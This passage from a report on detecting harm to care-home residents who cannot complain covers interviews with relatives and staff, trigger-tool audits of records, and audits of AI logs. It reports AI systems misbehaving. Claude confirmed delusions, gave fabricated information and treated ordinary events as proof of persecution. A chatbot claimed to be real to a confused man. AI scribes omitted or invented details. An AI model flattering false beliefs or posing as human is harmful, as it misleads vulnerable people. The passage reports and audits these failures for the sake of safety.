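The best-known surveys of nursing home residents' relatives come from Michigan. In 2005 and 2007, callers dialled random telephone numbers to find households with a family member in long-term care (Zhang, Page and colleagues, 2012, *Family Members' Reports of Non-Staff Abuse in Michigan Nursing Homes*). If homes had supplied lists of families instead, they could have left out the ones who might criticise them.

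In *Physical abuse of older adults in nursing homes* (2012), 24.3% of 452 relatives reported at least one incident of physical abuse by staff, with a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points. An analysis of 414 relatives from the 2005 survey put the rate of neglect over the previous 12 months at about 21%. Residents who needed more help with daily activities were at higher risk of both abuse and neglect. Those with behavioural difficulties were also at higher risk of both, though the finding for neglect was less certain. Many such residents cannot complain, and Zhenmei Zhang, who led the neglect study, told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, that they depend on carers for food, water and hygiene.

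Nobody confirmed the relatives' reports. Some relatives may have mistaken a fall for a blow, or reported as abuse what an investigator would call clumsy handling. Others will have missed abuse that left no mark. The survey figure is higher than the 14.1% that Yon and colleagues found in residents' own accounts of physical abuse, but those accounts leave out most people with severe dementia. Relatives could therefore be exaggerating, or they could be reporting on residents whom other surveys cannot reach.

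Investigations of complaints give some idea of how many such reports might be substantiated, but the rates vary widely. *Community Involvement in Combating Abuse Neglect and Mistreatment in Nursing Homes* includes American figures from around 1980. In one set, investigators substantiated 41.6% of complaints. In Connecticut, the health department substantiated 229 of 273 problems (84%), but an ombudsman's office had investigated these before passing them on. If investigators had substantiated even 40% of the Michigan reports of physical abuse, about one resident in ten would still have been physically abused.

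The surveys could not include residents who had no relatives, or whose relatives had no telephone or lived outside Michigan. They also captured only what relatives knew. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that families in Michigan often don't know that a relative's injury or death is under investigation.

### What relatives see and how they judge it

Many residents have no relative who visits often. Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures*, studied 726 residents with dementia in 50 English care homes. They found a staff member to answer for each resident, but recruited a relative or friend who visited at least once a fortnight for only 197 residents (27%). Some frequent visitors may have declined to take part.

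That share limits what family interviews can find. In the children's hospitals, interviewed families reported roughly 40% of the known harms to their own children, assuming that harm was equally common among children whose families were not interviewed. If care home relatives were just as observant but only 27% of residents had a relative to interview, interviews would find about 11% of harms (0.40 × 0.27). Better questions would not help the other 73% of residents, because interviewers would need to ask somebody else about them.

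Relatives also rate a person's quality of life differently from how the person rates it. Griffiths and colleagues used a scale on which 1 means full health. Residents who could answer rated themselves 0.78 on average, while staff rated the same residents 0.53. In a smaller group rated by relatives, residents rated themselves 0.69 and relatives rated them 0.41. Agreement about individual residents was also poor. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)* covered 1,330 people with dementia. Their self-ratings averaged 33.2 points and proxy ratings averaged 29.8, again with poor agreement.

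Staff and relatives were probably closer to the truth than residents about washing and dressing. Of the residents who answered, 76% said they had no problems with either, but staff said this of only 14% of residents and relatives of 10%. Most residents in the study had dementia at a stage when people usually need help to dress. It is less clear who was right about pain. Relatives reported it in 54% of residents, and staff and residents each in 28%, but the three groups did not describe the same set of residents, and no examination showed who was in pain.

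Part of the disagreement between proxies and the people they speak for comes from whether proxies are asked for their own opinion or asked to answer as the person would. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) pooled 96 studies. Proxies who gave their own opinion differed from the person by 0.53 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.25 for those who tried to answer as the person would. Only two of the studies used both approaches, so other differences between studies may explain some of the gap. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, relatives of 63 aged-care residents answered both ways and gave lower ratings than the residents in both cases.

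A relative with a gloomy view of someone's quality of life may still report harm, such as a bruise, accurately. Engel and colleagues note that proxies agree better with the person about things anyone can see, such as mobility, than about feelings. Anyone trying to detect harm should therefore ask relatives what they saw or heard, and when.

Fear can keep relatives quiet even when someone asks, as it did at Muckamore. Relatives find it easier to talk when the interviewer works for another organisation and telephones them at home. Anonymity has limits, however, because a manager who reads that a voice assistant told a resident to skip her insulin will know which resident it was.

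A relative may also be causing the harm, or may want something the person doesn't. Metromode's *Michigan ombudsman program advocates for residents in long-term care facilities* describes a family who disapproved of their grandmother's boyfriend, so they activated a power of attorney she had set up in case she lost capacity, and moved her. An interviewer who spoke only to that family would have heard that they were protecting her.

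### Care workers and independent advocates

Care workers see what happens at night and during washing, which relatives miss, and they will report a good deal if someone asks, as they did in the American study of ten nursing homes. After each night shift, Khan and colleagues gave hospital doctors a survey that took less than a minute, and the doctors completed 87% of the surveys they received.

That study gives a strong reason to ask both staff and families. The two groups reported adverse events at similar rates, but mostly different events. Nurses and doctors reported at most five of the 33 events that families described. Clinicians reported about 24 events, judging by the published rates, so the two groups together reported about half of the 113 known adverse events, compared with 29% for families alone.

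Care workers may stay silent because they switched off an alarm that kept sounding, or signed a note without checking it. A manager should tell them that the interview is about the system, and should not use their answers to discipline anyone for ordinary mistakes. Agency staff and cleaners are worth asking too, because they did not choose the system and may notice things that regular staff no longer do.

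Independent advocates have no job at the care home to protect and no stake in family disputes. American states have long-term care ombudsmen who advocate for residents. AgeWays' *Findings on the Long Term Care Ombudsman Program* (2024) reports that 53 programmes, including those in Washington, DC, Guam and Puerto Rico, serve people in licensed care facilities. Someone who talks to a companion app in her own flat would need an advocate from outside these programmes. Advocates also see a person less often than staff do, so they are better at following up a concern than at noticing a missed alert.

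### Asking the person

Interviewers should try asking the person first, because more people can answer than staff may expect. In the English study, 377 of the 726 residents completed at least one questionnaire about themselves. One questionnaire had 15 short items, each with the same four answers, from poor to excellent. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) reports on 382 people in Japan, with an average age of 86, who were asked four brief questions about mood and satisfaction. Home care nurses' ratings matched their answers better than families' ratings did. In the English care homes, relatives' ratings tracked residents' answers more closely than staff ratings did, so neither group is a dependable substitute for asking the person.

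Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* that such interviews can cover AI. They studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who had used chatbots, health apps and similar systems, and interviewed 31 of them directly. Interviewers used simple language, took one step at a time, let people set the pace and repeated answers back to check them. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, the interviewers spoke to a doctor or relative instead. The researchers used these accounts only as evidence of behaviour the doctor or relative could observe, and removed or qualified claims about what the person felt.

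Pictures help when words are difficult. The interviewer can show a photograph of the actual speaker or sensor, since "the AI" may mean nothing to the person, and ask them to place it beside a happy, unsure or unhappy face. Repeating this with the faces in a different order can show whether the person always chooses the one on the right.

**Yes-or-no questions** suit people who can nod, blink or press a switch, but people who are unsure or eager to please often say yes to everything. The interviewer can begin with four questions with known answers, two yes and two no. Someone who always says yes will get two wrong, and someone who guesses has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. The interviewer should then ask the important question in two opposite ways, such as "Do you like the voice?" and later "Do you want the voice to stop?"

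**Observing reactions** is the last resort when someone cannot answer at all. Suppose a voice assistant reminds a man to drink. A care worker tosses a coin before each reminder to decide whether the assistant or a person gives it, until each has given ten. If he turns away from eight of the assistant's reminders and two of the person's, a difference at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. He may dislike the volume rather than the assistant, so the next step is to lower the volume. Staff should stop the test if he becomes distressed.

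Nobody appears to have measured how many AI harms any of these three approaches finds.

### Whom to ask about an AI system, and when

Relatives do notice harm from chatbots. Peoria Public Radio (2026) carried a report on a support group for people who had spiralled into delusions during long chatbot conversations, which had grown to about 200 members, including some friends and relatives. Unlike Linda Wongbandue, these families already knew that a chatbot was involved. An interviewer should therefore start by telling interviewees which AI systems the affected person has contact with, ideally with a photograph of each.

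The best person to ask depends on what the system does:

| System | Whom to ask | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to the person | Someone who lives with or visits them; a care worker | Advice they followed, new "friends", purchases, changes in sleep |
| Monitors them | Night staff, and day staff who find them in the morning | Missed or ignored alerts, fewer checks, restrictions on movement |
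| Writes about them | A relative or care worker who knows them well and may see the note | Missing needs, false statements, care that changed afterwards |
| Decides about them | Whoever opens their letters; an advocate | Lost hours or services, and what happened next |

A reasonable but untested timetable is weekly interviews for the first month after a system arrives or changes substantially, then monthly interviews. An extra interview should follow any hospital admission or cut in services. If interviews take as long as they did in the children's hospitals, and a quarter of people raise a concern, they will average about six minutes each. Covering all 60 residents of the home with the fall detector once would take six hours with one informant per resident and 12 with two, not counting missed calls and follow-up.

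If that is too much, the home should begin with the 25 residents who cannot use a call bell. At the rate in the English study, about seven of them would have a relative or friend who visits every fortnight. A care worker or advocate would have to answer on behalf of the other 18. Interviewing whichever relatives are in the building would be easier but would mostly cover residents who already have someone watching over them.

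### When the relative bought the system

The relative who knows most about an AI system is often the one who provided it. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher with a poor memory who lives in Changchun, China. Her daughter Wu Min gave her a smart speaker and taught her to use an AI assistant on her phone. Chen has asked it whether she can safely take her blood pressure medicine with cold medicine. She values its patience and feels more at ease with the speaker around.

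Wu could be a useful informant, since she knows both her mother and the device. But she may be reluctant to find that her present gave dangerous advice, especially if it also lets her worry less. Asking her whether the speaker is a success invites her to defend it. She could more easily answer a factual question, such as whether her mother has changed how she takes any medicine. The interviewer should ask the same question of someone who did not choose the device, perhaps a neighbour or the pharmacist.

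A relative's control over the system can be the problem. One man in the study by Meng and colleagues could not change the time of a reminder without a family member's face recognition. Such checks may protect someone with severe impairment, but almost all participants with mild impairment described tensions between the safeguards and their independence. Meng and colleagues warn that these tensions become less visible as impairment progresses, because people lose the ability to object. If a relative sets the permissions, someone else should ask the person using the system what they would like to change.

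### Alerts to a trusted contact

Some developers now notify a relative without waiting to be asked. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets an adult ChatGPT user nominate one other adult, who must accept within a week. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that software looks for signs that the user may be seriously considering self-harm. If it finds them, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff aim to review the case within an hour. If they also find such signs, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

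The human review should reduce false alarms, and withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy. But the feature addresses suicide risk and would do little for most people who cannot complain. The user has to set it up beforehand, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user received no prompt to do so. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature also did not work in voice conversations, which some people with impaired sight or movement depend on. OpenAI said it was working on this and that adoption was good, but gave no adoption numbers.

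China has made a broader version compulsory for companion services. Rules in force since 15 July 2026 require providers to collect details of a guardian or emergency contact, according to a full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If the provider discovers a clear threat to the user's life or health, or a major financial loss under way or already suffered, it must intervene and promptly notify that person. The financial-loss requirement could help detect some scams. The rules do not cover services without sustained emotional interaction, such as customer service or factual question-answering, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

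It is not clear that either scheme would have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who was planning a visit, not self-harm. If a notice had gone out, though, his family would have learned that a chatbot was involved. Alerts also depend on the developer's software to recognise danger, so months without one are weak evidence that the person is safe. People who can still choose should decide who receives their alerts, and an interviewer should check from time to time that they still trust the recipient.

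### Six questions

The following questions for a relative, care worker or advocate adapt Khan and colleagues' approach to cover AI. The interviewer replaces "she" with the person's name and "the system" with an everyday name for the device or service.

1. When were you with her in the past month, and did you see or hear the system in use?
2. Has the system told her anything that was wrong, that frightened her, or that she acted on? What did it say, and what did she do?
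3. Did it ever fail to raise an alarm, give a reminder or record something when it should have?
4. Since it arrived, has anyone changed her checks, visits, medicines, care hours or freedom to move about?
5. Has she changed in how she sleeps, eats, spends money, or behaves when the system is on? When did you first notice?
6. Has anything else worried you, including anything you would rather not tell the staff, the family or whoever chose the system?

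The interviewer should first ask what the informant could have seen, because "no problems" from someone who visited once for an hour is much weaker evidence than the same answer from a care worker who did 12 night shifts. For every concern, the interviewer should note the date, approximate time and room, so that a reviewer can find the matching conversation or alert. Two people who did not choose the system should then judge whether harm occurred, and write "could not tell" where the evidence is missing. Comparing their findings with a separate audit can also help estimate how much harm both missed.

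If nobody can answer for a resident, the interviewer should write "nobody to ask" rather than "no concerns". The home will then have to check its records or watch the resident for signs of harm.

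## Auditing care records and AI logs

When nobody can speak for a resident, her file may be the only account of her past month. Nobody has time to read every file, and a manager who read only the files of people who had complained would never read hers. Reviewers who use a trigger tool start with a random sample, so a resident who cannot speak is as likely to be included as one who complains every day. An organisation can audit an AI system's logs in much the same way, but it has to allow for logs leaving out different things than care files do.

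### How a trigger tool works

The best-known version is the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American organisation, developed for hospitals in 2003. Adler, Moore and Federico (2015), in *IHI Skilled Nursing Facility Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, adapted it for skilled nursing facilities, which mainly provide short stays after hospital. A review has six steps:

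1. Each month, someone draws at least 20 records at random from the residents admitted in an earlier month, plus one or two spares. Records that are hard to obtain stay in the sample, because regularly leaving them out would bias it.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses, read each record separately for at most 25 minutes. They look only for the triggers on the list and the parts of the record connected with them.
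3. When they find a trigger, they check the nearby notes for harm. For example, a blood test may show that a resident's blood is clotting far too slowly. The test result is a trigger, and bleeding would be the harm. A fall is also only a trigger unless it injured the resident.
4. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on a joint version. A physician then checks it, without rereading the whole record, and makes the final decision.
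5. They grade each harm from E to I. E means temporary harm that needed treatment, F a longer stay or a transfer to hospital, G permanent harm, H harm that required someone to save the resident's life, and I harm that may have contributed to a death.
6. The facility plots the number of harms per 100 admissions, or per 1,000 days of care, from month to month.

At the full 25 minutes per record, the reading alone takes the two nurses about 17 hours a month between them.

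Reviewers can identify many triggers without a report from the patient. In *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (2025), reviewers read 360 records from a hospital's medical department and found 1,541 triggers, more than four per record. The most frequent included falls, pressure ulcers, the use of restraints, and disturbed sleep with agitation lasting more than 48 hours.

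### How much harm it finds

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events in the same 795 patients, adults who had stayed in one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. Together the methods found 393 adverse events. The Global Trigger Tool found 354 (90%), automated indicators that search discharge codes found 35 (9%), and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four (1%). The researchers had chosen these hospitals for their well-established safety programmes, so neglect alone does not explain the poor reporting.

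At one hospital, a separate team read everything available about the patients in the study. Judged against this fuller review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered at least one adverse event and flagged nobody wrongly. The automated indicators identified 5.8% of the harmed patients, and voluntary reports identified none.

Several of the researchers worked at IHI, which developed the tool. A bigger reason for caution is that the tool and the fuller review both relied on written information. Both would miss a harm that nobody recorded, and the calculated sensitivity would not change. The 94.9% is therefore the share of harmed patients the tool found among those whose records contained evidence of harm. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that their total is probably a minimum, because nobody watched the care as it happened. Daily record reviews in the American children's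 hospitals likewise missed a few events that only families reported.

Rates of harm vary widely across later studies. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 54 hospital studies and found rates from 2.5 to 140 adverse events per 100 admissions, with a pooled estimate of 30. Patient age explains some of the variation. The rate was 64 in studies with an average patient age over 70 and 26 in studies of younger patients. Reviewers' experience seems to matter as well, since those new to this work found 12 events per 100 admissions and experienced ones found 41. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences may account for part of these gaps.

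Two reviewers can also disagree about the same record. Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Eggenschwiler and colleagues cite values between 0.34 and 0.89 for the Global Trigger Tool, with an average of 0.65. Suppose two reviewers each find harm in 30 of the same 100 records. With a kappa of 0.65, both would find harm in about 23 records, and only one of them would find it in another 15. With a kappa of 0.34, both would find harm in about 16 records, and only one would find it in another 28.

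This is why the method uses two readers and a physician. It also means that the rate can change because the reviewers changed, even if safety did not. When a new reviewer joins, she and an experienced colleague should read the same 20 records before anyone compares this year's rate with last year's.

*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025), the most recent review, covers 100 studies. It reports an average sensitivity of 86.6%, specificity of 68.2% and positive predictive value of 54.5% for the Global Trigger Tool. These are simple averages from about ten studies, since two-thirds of the 100 reported no predictive values. The predictive values of individual triggers ranged from 0 to 100%.

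Software can search all electronic records for triggers, not just a small sample, but it produces many false alarms. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer et al., 2018), a review of 11 hospital studies, found a median positive predictive value of 40%. The same trigger's accuracy could vary widely between studies. A dose of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, indicated real harm in 20% of cases in one study and 91% in another. Current language models can interpret far more of a record than this older software, but a care home would still need to count how often each trigger on its own list indicates real harm.

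### Long-stay residents and missing care

Adler and colleagues warn that the nursing-facility version may not suit long-term residents, because its developers tested it on stays of 35 days or less. Reviewers normally read only the records from the first 30 days of a stay, but a person with advanced dementia may have lived in the home for years. A home could instead choose 20 residents at random each month and read the most recent 30 days of each file. This seems sensible but would need testing.

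The tool also leaves out, as far as possible, harm that staff caused by failing to act. A stroke from bleeding in the brain counts if the patient was taking a blood thinner, but a stroke does not count if it happened because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure. Adler and colleagues explain that evidence of omissions is more subtle and takes reviewers more time and judgement to find. They advise passing any omissions reviewers notice to the staff responsible for quality.

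That is a fair way to keep a monthly rate consistent, but it excludes much of the harm that matters here. The guidance cites a 2014 government study that estimated 33% of Medicare patients in skilled nursing facilities suffered an adverse event. Physicians judged 59% of these events preventable and attributed them largely to substandard treatment, inadequate monitoring and failure to provide necessary care.

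One remedy is to add triggers for gaps in the file, such as a month without a recorded weight, a new fracture without a painkiller, or a night with no record that anyone turned a resident who cannot turn herself. Software can find these gaps easily, but a reviewer then has to find out whether staff failed to provide the care or only failed to record it.

The third limit is the definition of harm, because the guidance does not count a complaint of pain without evidence of injury as an adverse event. A home that uses software to score pain should count untreated pain as harm. Otherwise, its audit will exclude the main risk of using that software.

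### When AI writes the record

If a human note-taker forgets to mention a bruise, a colleague on the next shift may record it. But a transcription tool that tends to leave out remarks about skin could omit bruises from every resident's file, and a trigger tool would then find none to follow up.

If an AI left harms out of the care notes, an audit of those notes would miss them, but its measured accuracy would not fall. Suppose residents, relatives and staff mention 100 harms in conversation, and the AI records only 80 of them in the notes. A trigger tool that finds 87% of recorded harms would find about 70 of the 100. A second team checking the tool by reading the same files in full would know of only the 80 recorded harms, so it would still calculate a sensitivity of 87%.

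Omissions in AI-written care notes are common enough to take seriously. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six tools that write notes for family doctors. All six left something out at least once, although their transcripts were good or excellent overall. *For the record* (2026), a review of such tools in health care, warns that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain omissions and made-up details serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

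AI notes can also be more complete than the ones they replace. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). A trigger tool might therefore find more harm after a home adopts an AI scribe simply because the notes contain more detail. The home should not treat a rise or fall in the count as evidence about its care until it has checked what the notes leave out.

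Auditors can check notes by comparing a random sample with recordings. A reviewer who has not seen the note listens to the recording and lists every symptom, injury, need and worry that anyone mentioned. She then looks for each item in the note. If she read the note first, its fluency would make the gaps harder to notice.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested an AI tool on video and sound from simulated medication histories and compared its entries with a person's. The tool got 46 of 2,160 items (2%) wrong, with 10 omissions and 36 incorrect entries. In one case, the patient was allergic to prawns, but the tool recorded no known allergies. An auditor who read only the finished form would have had no reason to question that entry. Medication histories cover a fixed set of items, so a rambling conversation about life at home would probably be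 harder to record and check.

Auditors still need this comparison when staff have approved the record. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and prejudice* reports that social workers take full responsibility for the transcription tools they use but differ considerably in how reliable and accurate they think the tools are. Someone who signs a record may have checked every sentence or only glanced at the page.

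Even a recording is not enough when somebody else speaks for the person. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two tools on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors, ten in interpreting the patient and ten in interpreting the clinician. One tool carried eight of the patient errors and three of the clinician errors into its notes. The other carried over all ten patient errors and two clinician errors. A reviewer who compared the note only with the interpreter's words would have considered most of the patient's mistranslated statements correct.

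A relative who speaks for a man with aphasia is in a similar position to the interpreter. If she doesn't mention that he is afraid of a care worker, even a perfect transcript will omit his fear. Some audits must therefore include the person himself, using pictures or yes-or-no questions if he can answer them and a physical examination if he can't. Hansen and Fossum checked records of pressure ulcers against bedside examinations.

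### What 1.5 million chatbot conversations revealed

A chatbot's log usually contains every message from both sides, which is far more than a care record holds about a conversation between a resident and a nurse. The number of messages makes the logs hard to audit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

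They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, language models did most of the reading:

1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A more capable model rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of potential harm. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability.
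3. The same model wrote short descriptions of how the user and Claude had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases in place of exact quotations.

The researchers could therefore study common patterns without reading the individual conversations behind them.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), or roughly 1,100 in the sample, had severe potential to distort reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or provided fabricated information. About one in 300, or roughly 5,000, showed signs of severe vulnerability. Claude more often reinforced a belief the user already had than invented something new, and users often asked for the reassurance. Some users believed that people were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof.

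The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. A care home where residents use a chatbot for company is likely to have a rate closer to those for relationships and health. The potential for harm also rose with the user's vulnerability.

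In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they had evidently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways not true to their values, and these users often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give a thumbs-down when they realise that something has gone wrong. An auditor who reads only the lowest-rated conversations will miss many in which the user was content with a false answer.

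The exact rates are uncertain. The main model's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The first model also discarded about one in ten of the relevant conversations. These harms are so rare that even a tiny error rate matters. If the main model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,100 severe cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture and should not be used for precise estimates.

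The study also does not show what happened to people afterwards. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone had followed bad advice unless the person mentioned it in that chat. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, or acted on one, in 0.048% of conversations, and consider this a minimum.

The vulnerability rating depends on what users reveal, and the researchers designed it to find people in distress, isolation or crisis. A woman with early dementia who calmly asks whether she should take her tablets again may appear no more vulnerable than anyone else. The one-in-300 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many users cannot complain.

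The higher ratings show that approval is poor evidence of safety, but they don't prove that people prefer harmful answers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply at the same point, and people who ask a chatbot for reassurance may simply be generous raters. All the conversations were with Claude, and other chatbots may have quite different rates.

A model using these categories would probably have flagged Thongbue Wongbandue's chat, because he mentioned his confusion and the chatbot claimed to be real. But a study based on group summaries would only have counted him in a total, so nobody would have called his wife.

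### Auditing the logs of people who cannot complain

To help a particular person, an auditor must be able to trace a worrying conversation back to them. The procedure proposed below adapts the trigger tool for a chatbot or voice assistant. An organisation should test it on a small sample first.

1. **Choose people first, then conversations.** A care home knows which residents cannot complain and can draw a random sample from that group, with a smaller sample of other residents for comparison. A developer usually has to sample from all its users. The number needed depends on how rare a harm the auditor wants to be able to find.
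2. **Read two weeks of each person's log.** Repetition and growing attachment may be invisible in one conversation.
3. **Mark the clues.** A language model can search all the logs. A human reader should then check the conversations it marked and a random selection of those it did not.
4. **Read the system's replies.** A clue is not a harm. The reader has to decide whether the system gave a false, dangerous or manipulative answer, or failed to give help that it should have given.
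5. **Find out what happened next.** Care notes, a relative or a pharmacist may reveal whether the person followed the advice.
6. **Ask a second reader to confirm the harm and grade it.** This person should understand the impairment and should not have chosen the system. A reader who knows nothing about the user can easily mistake a dangerous reply for a harmless one.
7. **Keep count.** The auditor records how often each clue led to a confirmed harm and rewrites or drops those that almost never do.

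The E-to-I scale covers physical harm, so the auditor also needs grades for fear, lost money and lost independence, as well as an option for "could not tell".

| Clue in the person's messages | What would be worrying in the system's replies | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a question within minutes, or asks it every day | Answers that contradict one another or become longer and harder to follow | The first answer was unclear, or the device misheard |
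| Seems mistaken about the date or period of life, such as getting ready for a job he left 20 years ago | Goes along with the mistake and gives directions to the office | A joke, a story, a typing error |
| Believes the system is a person, perhaps asking where it lives or planning to visit | Claims to be human or accepts the invitation | Good manners, deliberate role play |
| Accepts every suggestion, including contradictory ones | Keeps suggesting purchases, journeys or changes to medicines | Politeness, haste, indifference |
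| Says she has stopped a medicine, sent money or left home | Praises the decision or changes the subject | A doctor or relative has already agreed to it |

Compliance is the hardest of these clues to interpret, because most people accept most sensible suggestions. Auditors should look for places where the system changed its advice. If it recommended a walk and then a rest, and the person immediately agreed to both, his agreement is weak evidence of what he wanted.

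Some questions have no obviously right answer. A widow with dementia might ask a voice assistant every evening when her husband will be home. If it tells her that he is dead, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time. If it says he will be back at six, it is deceiving her, and she may wait by the door. The reviewers should agree beforehand how to judge such cases, with advice from people who know the person involved. Otherwise they will disagree at least as often as hospital reviewers do.

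A voice assistant's log may also contain errors, because it may hold only the software's transcript of what was said. If a stroke has slurred a man's speech, the transcript may make him seem confused when he asked a sensible question. The auditor should listen to some of the original audio if the device keeps it. The device may also fail to respond to his voice at all, which would leave the log empty, as if he had chosen not to use the device.

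### Why the clues should not become a diagnosis

Software meant to identify users with dementia from their messages, so that they can be protected, could flag mostly people who don't have it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users have dementia, and the software correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 160 people with dementia and miss the other 40. It would also flag 980 people without dementia, who would make up about six out of seven of those flagged.

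People wrongly flagged might include someone writing in a second language, a novelist testing dialogue, or a person with aphasia whose judgement is sound. A false label could lead a relative to take over the account or a company to restrict what the user can do.

The auditor should therefore record the behaviour, such as "asked the same question nine times in an hour", and leave diagnosis to a clinician who sees the person. If the behaviour is new or has suddenly worsened, someone should arrange that visit promptly.

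Many improvements don't require knowing anyone's diagnosis. A chatbot that says it is a machine whenever someone sincerely asks will protect people with dementia without anyone having to identify them. Care home staff already know the diagnoses they need for sampling, so they have no reason to guess them from the logs. They still need rules about who may open a private conversation.

### Finding alerts that never happened

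An alert log records only the alarms a system raised, so an auditor looking for missed alarms has to start with other evidence. As a useful precedent, Adler and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to obtain hospital records if a resident goes to hospital during the stay or within seven days after it, since these may show how badly the resident was hurt.

For a fall detector, the auditor lists falls from hospital records, ambulance visits, morning rounds and relatives. She then searches the alert log for that resident's room, from the last time anyone saw the resident safe until someone found them. There are three possible results:

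- The system raised an alert and staff came promptly.
- It raised an alert but nobody came, or they came late.
- It raised no alert, in which case the next step is to check whether the sensor was connected and working.

All these sources help find individual failures, but some would distort an estimate of the detector's sensitivity. Staff learn of some falls only because the alarm sounded, so including them would make the estimate too high. Residents whom staff find on the floor in the morning are mostly people for whom the alarm failed, so counting them would make the estimate too low. Broken bones are a fairer basis, because most residents with a broken hip will reach hospital whether or not the alarm sounded.

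Suppose hospital records show that eight residents broke a bone in a night-time fall last year. The detector's log contains an alert for six of them, and staff answered five of those alerts promptly. The detector's sensitivity for these falls was 75%, but only 63% of the residents received prompt help. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, but enough to justify finding out what happened to the other three residents. Hospital records can take months to arrive, so the home needs to keep its alert logs for at least a year and should make sure the supplier does not delete them earlier.

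The same reasoning applies to software that scores pain. The auditor can look up residents' scores for the week when they had a condition that usually hurts, such as a new fracture or shingles. A series of low scores among residents not taking painkillers would be a strong reason to examine the software.

### Decisions that nobody challenged

A decision log should record the system's inputs, output and software version, and the name of anyone who accepted or changed the result. With these, an auditor can recalculate some decisions by hand and find errors like those in Arkansas. To find out whether a correctly calculated decision was also a good one, a clinician has to assess the case without seeing the system's recommendation.

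The auditor should sample decisions that nobody appealed. In the earlier illustration based on the plaintiffs' figures for nH Predict, nobody appealed 99,800 of the 100,000 denials. If clinicians reviewed a random 200 of those and disagreed with 60, the estimated error rate would be 30%, with a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points. That would be roughly 30,000 people, an estimate that doesn't depend on any of them complaining. Two clinicians should assess each case, because clinicians sometimes disagree with each other.

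The decision log leaves out people whose cases never reached the system. For example, a hospital might discharge a woman who has no family, and nobody might apply for care on her behalf. The auditor can look for people like her by comparing the log with a list of everyone who left hospital needing help at home. The log may also include decisions that were calculated correctly from incomplete assessments. If an AI-written summary left out a man's difficulty swallowing, the system would calculate his care hours without it, and so would anyone who checked the calculation. Each audit should therefore include visits to a few people to compare their needs with those recorded in their files.

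## Watching without warning

Records contain only what somebody wrote down or a machine stored. An observer in the lounge can see that a woman's cup has been out of her reach all morning, which nobody is likely to record. But staff who expect an observer may move the cup, so many regulators don't say when they are coming. *Publication of inspection frameworks*, a study of Dutch regulation, notes that the Dutch health inspectorate generally arrives unannounced. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006, and Australia now requires short-notice assessments of all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Researchers have seldom tested whether such visits find more problems.

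### Does surprise help?

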